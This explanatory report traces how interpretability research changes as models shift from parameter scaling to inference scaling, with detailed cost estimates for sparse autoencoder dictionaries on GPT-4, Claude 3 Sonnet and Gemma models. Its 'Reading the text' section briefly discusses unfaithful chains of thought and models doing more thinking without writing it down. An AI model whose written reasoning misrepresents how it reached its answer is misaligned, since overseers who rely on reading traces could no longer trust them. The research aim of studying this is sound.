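# How the move from parameter scaling to inference scaling changes interpretability research

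## Background: two ways to spend computation and three things to read

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to trying to recover human-readable source code from a program's compiled binary. Much of this effort now goes into large language models, which predict how a text continues.

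For years developers improved language models mainly by making them bigger. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers, and other developers soon built similar models. These models write out many of their intermediate results in plain text. Interpretability researchers had designed most of their methods for the numbers inside the network, so it was unclear whether the change would help them or just give them more to do.

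### How a transformer produces one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

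At the start of a pass, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both read from the residual stream, compute something and add the result back in. Attention moves information between tokens, so the stream at the last word of a question can pick up what the model has computed about the first word. The MLP processes each token separately, through units called neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. After the top layer, a final step converts the last token's vector into scores for each possible next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

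The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets. They are the entries of the matrices each layer uses to read, compute and write, and they stay the same for every user and every question. The activations, which include the residual stream vectors and the outputs of the neurons, are the numbers the network computes from a particular text. Changing one word of the prompt changes them.

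### Larger passes or more of them

Parameter scaling means giving a model more weights and more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection. The extra weights go into a wider residual stream, more neurons and more layers, so each forward pass does more arithmetic. Inference scaling means using more computation when the model runs, mostly by having it generate more reasoning tokens. The model then does more forward passes of the same size, linked by the tokens it writes.

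If parameter scaling makes a model ten times as expensive to run, every question costs ten times as much, including the trivial ones. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that inference scaling lets a user spend a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on an easy one. The range is wide. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model at the time.

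In practice the two kinds of scaling are not fully separate. Models have to learn to use long reasoning well, and developers teach them largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a good result, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces extended reasoning chains and self-reflection to this training. A reasoning model therefore has different weights from the model it was trained from, but the same number of them.

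### One sum, done two ways

A small example problem is how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with 3 boxes of 14 and gives away 5. The boxes hold 42 pencils, and taking away 5 leaves 37.

Suppose the model must give only the answer, and 37 is a single token. The model then has one forward pass to produce it. If it multiplies first and subtracts second, 42 must be represented in a residual stream vector somewhere in the middle layers, where later layers read it, but it never appears in the output. To find it, a researcher needs a tool that reads activations. One such tool is the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. It uses a linear map for each layer to translate the activations there into words from the model's vocabulary. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses did. The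 model may also never compute 42. It could, for instance, work out the last digit and the rough size of the answer along separate paths and combine them at the end.

When the model writes out "3 × 14 = 42, and 42 − 5 = 37", the 42 becomes an input token. The pass that produces the 37 receives it at the bottom layer, along with the words of the question, and can use all of its layers for the subtraction. This hardly matters for two operations, but a single pass may run out of layers on forty operations that each depend on the one before. A model that writes out its steps can use all of its layers again for each token.

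Written tokens have this role because of how information moves through a transformer. When the model processes a new token, attention at layer 30 reads what the earlier tokens' streams held on entering layer 30. Information can therefore move to later tokens and higher layers, but not back down the stack. Only the chosen token gets from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next. So in an ordinary transformer, a chain of dependent steps too long for the stack has to go through text at some point. Much of the computation is still not written down. Later passes read earlier activations directly through attention, and the multiplication that gave 42 happened inside a pass, so the text contains its result but not its method.

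### Reading the weights

A researcher who wants to understand a model can study its weights, its activations or its text. The weights are the most ambitious choice, because they are fixed and apply to every possible input. *A Mathematical Framework* describes a very simple case, a transformer with no layers. Without running the model, a researcher can multiply the matrix that turns tokens into vectors by the matrix that turns vectors into scores. The product is a table of which token tends to follow which, with "Obama" likely after "Barack".

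Even a one-layer model is hard to interpret from its weights alone. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an August 2026 note from Anthropic, researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between parts that a person can interpret. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers conclude that this connection is interference, a by-product of squeezing so many connections through a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Such by-products are common and can't be identified by size alone. To separate them from the useful connections, the researchers measured each connection's effect on the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens of text. They could delete the 70 per cent with the least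 effect with almost no loss of accuracy. Measuring these effects requires running the model, so the analysis depends on activations as well as weights.

Some methods use only the model's weights, though this is unusual among current tools. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents one that needs no data or forward passes. It searches the weights for directions that align very strongly with a few vocabulary words and hardly at all with the rest, a pattern that tends to appear when a neuron encodes one coherent concept.

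### Reading the activations

Activations come from a single run, so findings about them strictly hold only for the inputs the researcher tried. But the model's computation on those inputs took place in the activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists what most current tools build on: learned features, directions in the residual stream, and separate models that describe activations in ordinary language.

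In this literature, a feature is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable concept or role. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) writes an activation vector as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is active. With word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

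A neural network layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to pack five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept more than two. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the directions for these features overlapped.

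An example with five features in two dimensions shows why rarity matters. The features' directions have length one and are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along its two neighbours are 0.31, and the readings along the two far directions are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the same steps give zero for both and 0.31 for the inactive feature between them. Such errors do little harm if two features are seldom active together.

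Researchers who want to undo this packing mostly use dictionary methods, above all the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* introduces these methods as ways to break activations down into features. Because they take activations as input and describe activations, it is wrong to call them "weight-level", a label people often apply to all work on a model's insides to distinguish it from reading the text. The distinction matters once models reason at length, because the number of weights stays fixed while activations accumulate with every token. A 96-layer model that writes 20,000 tokens produces 1.92 million residual stream vectors, counting one per token and layer.

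Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models contain. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its classic evidence, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Other results support this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. These findings only concern neurons, however. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons feeding it, and Linsefors still expects something like superposition there in *I don't expect superposition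 in transformer MLP neurons* (2026).

The idea that features are directions has critics. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single vector that, added to a model's activations at four different strengths, steered the model towards four different tasks. If a vector's direction stood for one concept and its length for the intensity of that concept, changing the strength should not change the task. Hewitt grants that linear methods often work well but objects to assuming that they will.

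### Reading the text

The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and a reasoning trace is the complete chain of thought from one run. The trace is the part of the run that the model passes on as words, and it is by far the easiest part to study because reading it requires neither access to the network nor a second model to decode it.

Its value depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Correct reasoning can still be unfaithful. A model might arrive at 37 in its first pass and then write out the multiplication and subtraction because worked solutions in its training data look like that. Every line would be true, but none would have contributed to the answer. A researcher can test for this by changing the 42 in the trace to 52 and letting the model continue. If it now writes 47,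 the later passes used the written number. If it still writes 37, either the answer came from elsewhere or the model corrected the error without writing the correction down, and the text alone may not show which. Hu and colleagues list unfaithful chains of thought among the known failures of reasoning models, along with hallucination and overthinking.

Inference scaling could help interpretability by keeping networks small, if a modest model that reasons for longer can do the work of a larger one. Size does seem to affect how hard a model's internals are to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as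 many as the smallest. But reasoning for longer also produces more tokens, each with its own activations, so it is unclear whether smaller models that do this are easier to analyze or only spread the same difficulty over more passes.

The other half of the question is whether the text these models write makes internal analysis less necessary. A safety team could learn much of what it wants to know by reading a faithful trace. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. A reader cannot tell from the trace alone how much is missing.

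## 2023 to mid-2024: what feature dictionaries cost as models grew

Before reasoning models appeared, the main practical doubt about interpretability was whether its methods would scale to larger networks. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer. The worry was that the technique would need too much compute, or stop working, on the models people actually use.

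Two papers tested this in 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4. Both found recognisable features and published enough numbers for a rough estimate of the compute a complete dictionary would need, which was discouragingly high.

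### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE processes one activation vector at a time, usually the residual stream at one chosen layer. This vector, x, has d numbers, where d is the width of the residual stream. The dictionary has n entries, with n much larger than d. Gao and colleagues call these entries latents, a useful word because an entry the SAE learns may not match a feature the model uses.

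In the first step, the encoder computes how strongly each latent is present:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The vector b_pre shifts the activations to be roughly centred on zero. The matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and the dot product of that row with the shifted activations gives a number for the latent. The encoder then adds an offset from b_enc, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The output z lists the strengths of the n latents, nearly all of which are zero if training goes well.

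In the second step, the decoder rebuilds the original vector from these strengths:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent, so the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active latent's column by that latent's strength and adds the results.

Training adjusts both matrices to reduce a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second term is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher has to tune. This second term makes the latents sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. Without it, the SAE could rebuild every vector from thousands of latents, and no single latent would have to stand for anything.

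The penalty has a side effect. One way to reduce it is to make every strength a little too small, so the SAE systematically underestimates how active its latents are. Gao and colleagues avoided this with an older method, TopK, which keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The researcher now chooses the number of active latents directly. The penalty is unnecessary, and the loss is just the reconstruction error.

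In the earlier example of five features spaced around a circle, removing the interference left a single active feature at 0.69 instead of 1. TopK with k = 1 keeps that feature at full strength, and the reconstruction is exact. But TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the token is, so k = 1 would lose one feature when two are active.

Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead latents, which never activate. A latent that is never in the top k doesn't affect the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the main loss. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. In some tests without preventive measures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died.

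The paper used two remedies for dead latents. It started each latent with its encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so that the latent initially read and wrote the same direction. It also added a second loss that trained the most promising dead latents, typically 512 of them, to predict the error left by the main reconstruction, so that they could become active again. This loss added about 10 per cent to the computation.

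### Bigger dictionaries, bigger models

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They found that larger dictionaries need more data. For a dictionary of size n, the number of tokens an SAE needs before its error stops falling grows as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4.

The computation per token also grows in proportion to n, so the total grows as about n^1.65 for GPT-4. Doubling the dictionary roughly triples the computation needed to train it fully, and a dictionary ten times as large needs about 45 times as much. These estimates are probably too low for very large dictionaries. The number of training tokens grows more slowly than n, so each latent gets fewer tokens to learn from as the dictionary grows, and Gao and colleagues note that this cannot continue forever.

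The extra latents also buy less and less. For GPT-4, the error of a fully trained SAE fits this formula, as long as k is small:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to about 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20. A dictionary of 1 million latents would leave 36 per cent of the variation unexplained, and one of 16 million would leave 30 per cent. The 0.20 does not depend on n, so if the fit held at every size, at least a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained however many latents the SAE had.

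Gao and colleagues had not been sure there would be such a floor. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. In either case, a bigger dictionary of the same kind would not remove the floor.

The most important result for parameter scaling, from Gao and colleagues, is that with k held constant, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Interpreting a larger model this way therefore takes more compute. Its residual stream is usually wider, and it needs more latents, which need more training tokens. It also usually has more layers, and each layer needs its own dictionary unless one dictionary can cover several.

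### The GPT-4 dictionary

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from a single layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Their methods for preventing dead latents left only 7 per cent dead at the end of training. They did not have enough computing power to train this SAE until its error stopped falling.

Gao and colleagues cut the training text into contexts of 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, so the dictionary's training data contained no activations from deep inside a long document or from thousands of tokens into a chain of reasoning. They thought that 64 tokens might be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

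To test how much the dictionary had captured, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run as usual. They calculated that the model then predicted text only as well as an ordinary language model pretrained with 10 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4.

A language model's prediction error falls quickly at the start of pretraining and very slowly at the end, so a small increase in error can cancel out the gains from most of the pretraining compute. The 10 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary contained 10 per cent of GPT-4's features, or that GPT-4 lost 90 per cent of its abilities. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which counts setting the residual stream to zero as 0 per cent and leaving it untouched as 100. Gao and colleagues distrust that scale because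 zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

The 10 per cent figure is more informative about what the reconstruction leaves out. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation would probably lack much of what made GPT-4 worth studying. A researcher who looked only at the reconstruction would be studying a noticeably weaker model, even though just one layer had been replaced.

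The features were of mixed quality. Some responded to the same idea in several languages, or to technical concepts such as rings in algebra. But when the researchers looked at random activations as well as the strongest ones, they judged that a large fraction of the GPT-4 features did not yet respond cleanly to one thing.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three ReLU SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

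Dead latents were a much bigger problem here. They made up about 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, or about 12 million. OpenAI's dictionary had around 15 million live latents despite being half the size, which means much of the waste was avoidable.

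Templeton and colleagues ran many smaller experiments with different numbers of latents and training steps to decide how to allocate their computation. With the best split between the two, the loss fell roughly as a power law of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by about the same proportion. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Anthropic did not publish the model's size and left the units off some plots, so outsiders can't use this law to calculate the absolute amount of computation needed.

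The largest dictionary was still far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that a concept's frequency in the training data largely determined whether it had its own feature. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have that chance.

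Going from 12 million live latents to a billion is a factor of about 83. If training compute grows as n^1.65, as it did for GPT-4, training would take about 1,500 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues point out that the data may have to grow in direct proportion to the number of features, if an SAE has to encounter each one a fixed number of times. Compute would then grow as n², or by a factor of about 7,000. Both estimates assume that the share of dead latents stays the same.

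Researchers may not need a separate feature for every concept. Templeton and colleagues note that a model could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Larger dictionaries contain new features, but they also split old ones. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. So there may be no fixed number of features to find. The researchers had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would recognise a complete set.

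"Scaling Monosemanticity" says its dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. It also says that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model, which would be unworkable without far more efficient methods.

### What one dictionary costs

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) estimates the compute for training an SAE with the standard rule that training a network takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. An SAE has n × d parameters in its encoder and the same number in its decoder, so training it on T tokens takes about 12 × n × d × T operations.

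OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so the example below borrows GPT-3's, which is 12,288. With 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens, the cost is

12 × (1.6 × 10⁷) × 12,288 × (4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 9.4 × 10²² operations.

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, according to Lambda's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*. Training an SAE dictionary for one of its layers would take up to 30 per cent as many. Although an SAE is a simple network, this one would have about 390 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3.

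This is an upper limit because most entries of z are zero. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the multiplications by zero in the decoder and the training updates. The encoder still has to compute a value for every latent to find the largest ones. That step takes 2 of the 12 operations, so the software can reduce the total by at most a factor of six.

Researchers also have to run the language model to collect activations for training the dictionaries. A model of GPT-3's size performs about 2 operations per parameter per token, so processing 40 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²² operations. One run can supply activations from all the layers.

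| Illustrative cost, at GPT-3's width | Operations | Compared with training GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on 40 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²² | 4% |
| One dictionary, with the greatest possible saving | 1.6 × 10²² | 5% |
| One dictionary, with no saving | 9.4 × 10²² | 30% |
| 96 dictionaries, with the greatest possible saving | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |
| 96 dictionaries, with no saving | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 29 times |

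Even with efficient software, giving each of GPT-3's 96 layers a dictionary of this size would take about five times as much compute as training the model, and the dictionaries would still be incomplete. This agrees with what Templeton and colleagues expected.

Researchers who save the activations to disk also have to pay for storage. At 2 bytes per number, 40 billion vectors of width 12,288 from one layer take up about 1 petabyte (a million gigabytes).

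The compute needed to train a dictionary doesn't depend on how long the model reasons when someone uses it, but applying the dictionary also takes compute. To find the active latents on a new token, the encoder has to compute a reading for each of the 16 million latents, which takes about 3.9 × 10¹¹ operations. Running GPT-3 on that token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹. Examining one layer with a dictionary this large would therefore take about as much compute as running GPT-3, and the total would grow with every token of reasoning.

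Mudide and colleagues tried to reduce the encoder's computation. Their Switch SAE splits the dictionary among several smaller SAEs, and a routing network sends each activation to only one of them. With 64 smaller SAEs, each activation passes through about a sixty-fourth of the dictionary. On GPT-2 small, this often reached the same error as an ordinary TopK SAE with about a tenth of the training computation. However, some features are useful in more than one of the smaller SAEs, so the Switch SAE learns them more than once. It needs more latents than a TopK SAE to reach a given error, and someone has to label the duplicates too.

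### Every layer of a smaller model

For *Gemma Scope*, released in July 2024, Google DeepMind instead trained modest dictionaries on every layer of two fairly small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters). The dictionaries covered each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. They used JumpReLU, a variant that gives each latent its own threshold and leaves any reading above it unchanged. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

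*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The 400 have over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. In total, they used over 20 per cent of GPT-3's training computation, or more than 6 × 10²² operations, which is less than the upper limit worked out above for one GPT-4-sized dictionary.

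The suite took this little computation because the models are narrower and the dictionaries much smaller. Most dictionaries have between 16,000 and 131,000 latents, and only a few layers have one with a million. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the release, puts the total at about 15 per cent of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B. This is consistent with the warning from Templeton and colleagues, which was about finding all the features. Gemma Scope covers every layer of these two models, but its dictionaries are far too small to contain everything a 9-billion-parameter model knows. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the team trained SAEs on only three layers.

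Storage was a serious burden. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. For Gemma 2 9B, activations from 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes for each recorded location in each layer. They still found this worthwhile because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same activations, and keeping the data on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate it. Reading the data back was another bottleneck. An SAE has so few layers that it processes data very quickly, so training just one on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required more than a gibibyte of data per second.

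In December 2025 the same group released Gemma Scope 2, which covers all sizes of the newer Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports training over 1 trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as a year and a half earlier. According to the team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer now has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and four layers in each model also have one with a million. The 27-billion-parameter model therefore has the full layer coverage that its predecessor lacked, but the largest dictionaries are still about a sixteenth the size of the one OpenAI trained on GPT-4.

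The new release also includes dictionaries that span several layers. A model can build up one feature gradually across layers, and separate SAEs will then find incomplete versions of it or list it several times. A dictionary trained on all those layers together can represent it once, but each latent may need a direction in every later layer as well as its own. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. The computation grows at the same rate unless the software exploits sparsity, which makes the growth roughly proportional to the number of layers.

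To save time, McDougall and colleagues started these larger dictionaries from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. Even so, they built the version that covers every layer only for the two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion parameters). For the larger models, they trained multi-layer dictionaries on four selected layers.

Researchers found a way to use less compute on SAEs for the chat versions of the models. Instead of training new SAEs, they trained the original models' SAEs a little further on activations from chat responses. Additional training of a language model therefore doesn't always require training a new SAE from scratch. This shortcut doesn't work for a larger language model, because its residual stream is different.

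### Storing fewer activations

A more recent result suggests that much of the stored data was unnecessary. An SAE can train on the same activations several times, but until recently researchers had little evidence on how much repetition it could tolerate. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested this by holding the total amount of training fixed and varying how many of the activations were unique. The runs ranged from one in which every activation was new to one in which the SAE went through a small store 128 times.

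Very small stores of activations gave poor results, but quality soon levelled off as they grew. In the main experiments, on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, a store between an eighth and a sixty-fourth of the full size was nearly as good as using fresh activations. The largest saving came from a dictionary of 16,000 latents trained on 1.28 billion tokens. It needed 20 million unique activations, which reduced the storage from 9.54 tebibytes to about 153 gibibytes. The results depend on how much loss of quality counts as negligible. Under a stricter standard, the saving for one of the larger dictionaries fell to a factor of four.

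A small store eventually fails because it lacks some rare features, and the SAE cannot learn a missing feature however often it goes through the store. If a feature appears on a fraction p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from a store of U tokens is (1 − p)^U. A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens has about a 14 per cent chance of being absent from a store of 20 million tokens, but only about a one in 10 million chance with 160 million.

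Larger dictionaries are supposed to capture rarer features, so they need more stored activations. In the longest runs, the number of unique activations required grew in proportion to dictionary size, from 20 million for 16,000 latents to 160 million for 128,000, or roughly 1,250 per latent. If this ratio held, a dictionary of 16 million latents would need about 20 billion unique activations, half the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used to train its GPT-4 dictionary. This extrapolates to a dictionary more than a hundred times larger than any that Koriagin and colleagues tested, and they ran each setting only once on models of up to 8 billion parameters. But it suggests that repeating activations helps least with the dictionaries that take the most compute to train.

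Repetition also does not reduce the computation needed to train the SAE, which still processes the same total number of activations. It only reduces the work of running the language model to produce them. In the GPT-3-sized example, with efficient software, that work is a little under half of the total, so even a store one-eighth the size would reduce the overall computation by a factor of only about 1.7.

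### Labelling and checking the features

A newly trained dictionary is a list of unlabeled directions. Someone still has to work out what each latent responds to and check the answer, and the training costs above don't include that work.

When a dictionary has millions of latents, language models have to do most of the labelling. Usually, one model is given passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of it. A second model, given only that description, predicts where the latent will activate in other text, and the description is scored by how accurate those predictions are.

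Gao and colleagues give an example of a description that scored well but was too broad. The feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Its description, "stop", scored well because it covered every case where the feature was active, even though it also covered many where it was not. This problem is worse in larger dictionaries, because their features are more specific and overly broad labels are easier to miss. To catch such errors, researchers also have to test the label on text where the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues found this extremely expensive when GPT-4 made the predictions, so they switched to a much cheaper method that describes features as short patterns of words with gaps. These patterns can express only very simple ideas.

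Templeton and colleagues checked four features much more carefully. For each, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, rate how well the text matched the feature's description at about 1,000 activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). The strongest activations matched well and weaker ones less so, which showed that when a feature was active, the text usually fit its description. Showing that a feature activates whenever its concept appears was harder, and they had no rigorous way to do it on a large scale. They had also chosen these four features for being easy to interpret.

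Labelling a dictionary once takes fairly little compute, but checking every label properly could take more than training the dictionary did. As a rough estimate, suppose a labelling model of GPT-3's size reads 20 passages of 100 tokens for each of the 12 million live latents in the largest Claude dictionary. That takes about 8 × 10²¹ operations, or 3 per cent of GPT-3's training compute. If the model instead rates 1,000 passages for each latent, as Claude 3 Opus did for those four, the total rises to about 4 × 10²³ operations, which is more than GPT-3's entire training.

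Mudide and colleagues spent less by using a simpler test, in which the model predicts only whether a feature is active somewhere in a passage, not on which words, and by applying it to a random sample of 1,000 features. McDougall and colleagues used a similar test for Gemma Scope 2 and found that rarely active features tend to be easier to interpret. This is encouraging for large dictionaries, since most of the features they add are rare. But the same team notes that researchers still do not agree on how to measure SAE quality, so a good score on such a test is only partial evidence of it.

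A correct label also does not show what a feature does inside the model. Templeton and colleagues tested this by changing features while Claude was running. When they set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. To find which features mattered for a particular answer, they switched off the active ones one at a time and measured the change in the output. This takes a separate forward pass for every active feature at every token, which was manageable for their prompts of a sentence or two. With up to 300 active features per token, a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens could require 6 million forward passes for one layer. They also used a much faster estimate based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature. In their examples, this estimate had a correlation of 0.8 with the full test.

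## Late 2024 to early 2025: would smaller models that think longer be easier to interpret?

The dictionary results of 2024 linked the resources needed to interpret a model to its size. That September, OpenAI announced o1 with a chart showing two ways to raise its accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. The company could give the model more reinforcement learning or let it use more computation on each question, and neither method needs a bigger network. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) reproduces the chart and argues that it marked a break with the years of scaling up pretraining.

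OpenAI showed o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. That month, Ryan Kidd of the AI safety training programme MATS wrote in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that o3 had solved 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of problems that each take expert mathematicians hours. At its highest setting, o3 also cost about $3,000 per puzzle on the ARC-AGI reasoning test. If developers kept improving models by spending more on inference, the networks that interpretability researchers study might stop growing.

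### Kidd's argument

Kidd compares two hypothetical future models of equal ability. "GPT-6" gets its ability from size, while "o5" gets it from long reasoning and so probably has far fewer parameters. Methods that examine a network part by part, such as labelling every neuron, would then have less to examine in o5.

But the two models might contain about the same number of features. In that case o5 would have to pack them more densely, with more superposition, which could make them harder to extract. Kidd thought this might be a worse obstacle to scaling interpretability than the number of parameters, but called the implications unclear and worth investigating. Overall, the post was mildly positive about inference scaling, largely because Kidd hoped that people could supervise models by reading their chains of thought.

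### What a smaller model would save

The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder depends heavily on the number of features, or latents, it learns. At the rate measured on GPT-4, training one with n latents on vectors of width d takes compute proportional to n^1.65 × d. Halving the width alone halves the compute, and halving the number of latents as well divides the original amount by 2 × 2^1.65, or about 6.3.

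The gap is wider for a whole model. A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its width squared times its number of layers. If a model has a tenth of the parameters and the same proportions, its width and its number of layers both fall to about 46 per cent. What a dictionary for every layer then costs depends on what happened to the features:

| In a model with a tenth of the parameters | Saving on dictionaries for all layers |
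|---|---|
| Each layer has a tenth as many features | about 200 times cheaper |
| Each layer has as many features as before | about 4.6 times cheaper |
| The same total number of features is spread over fewer layers | about 1.3 times cheaper |

The last row assumes that each feature belongs to a single layer. Many features persist across layers, so a model that kept all its features would probably fall between the last two rows. Gao and colleagues had found that larger models need larger dictionaries. Size and ability rose together in their series of models, so the result can't show which of the two created the need for larger dictionaries, and it doesn't clearly support the first row.

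Denser packing could also make features harder to recover, regardless of the resources used. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that how much harder depends on the method. If a layer stores N features and k of them are active at once, a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can succeed, under suitable conditions, with a layer width proportional to k × ln(N/k). For 100 active features, going from 1 million stored features to 2 million raises the required width by only about 8 per cent. On this account, storing more features in a layer makes them only slightly harder to recover with such a method, as long as few are active at once.

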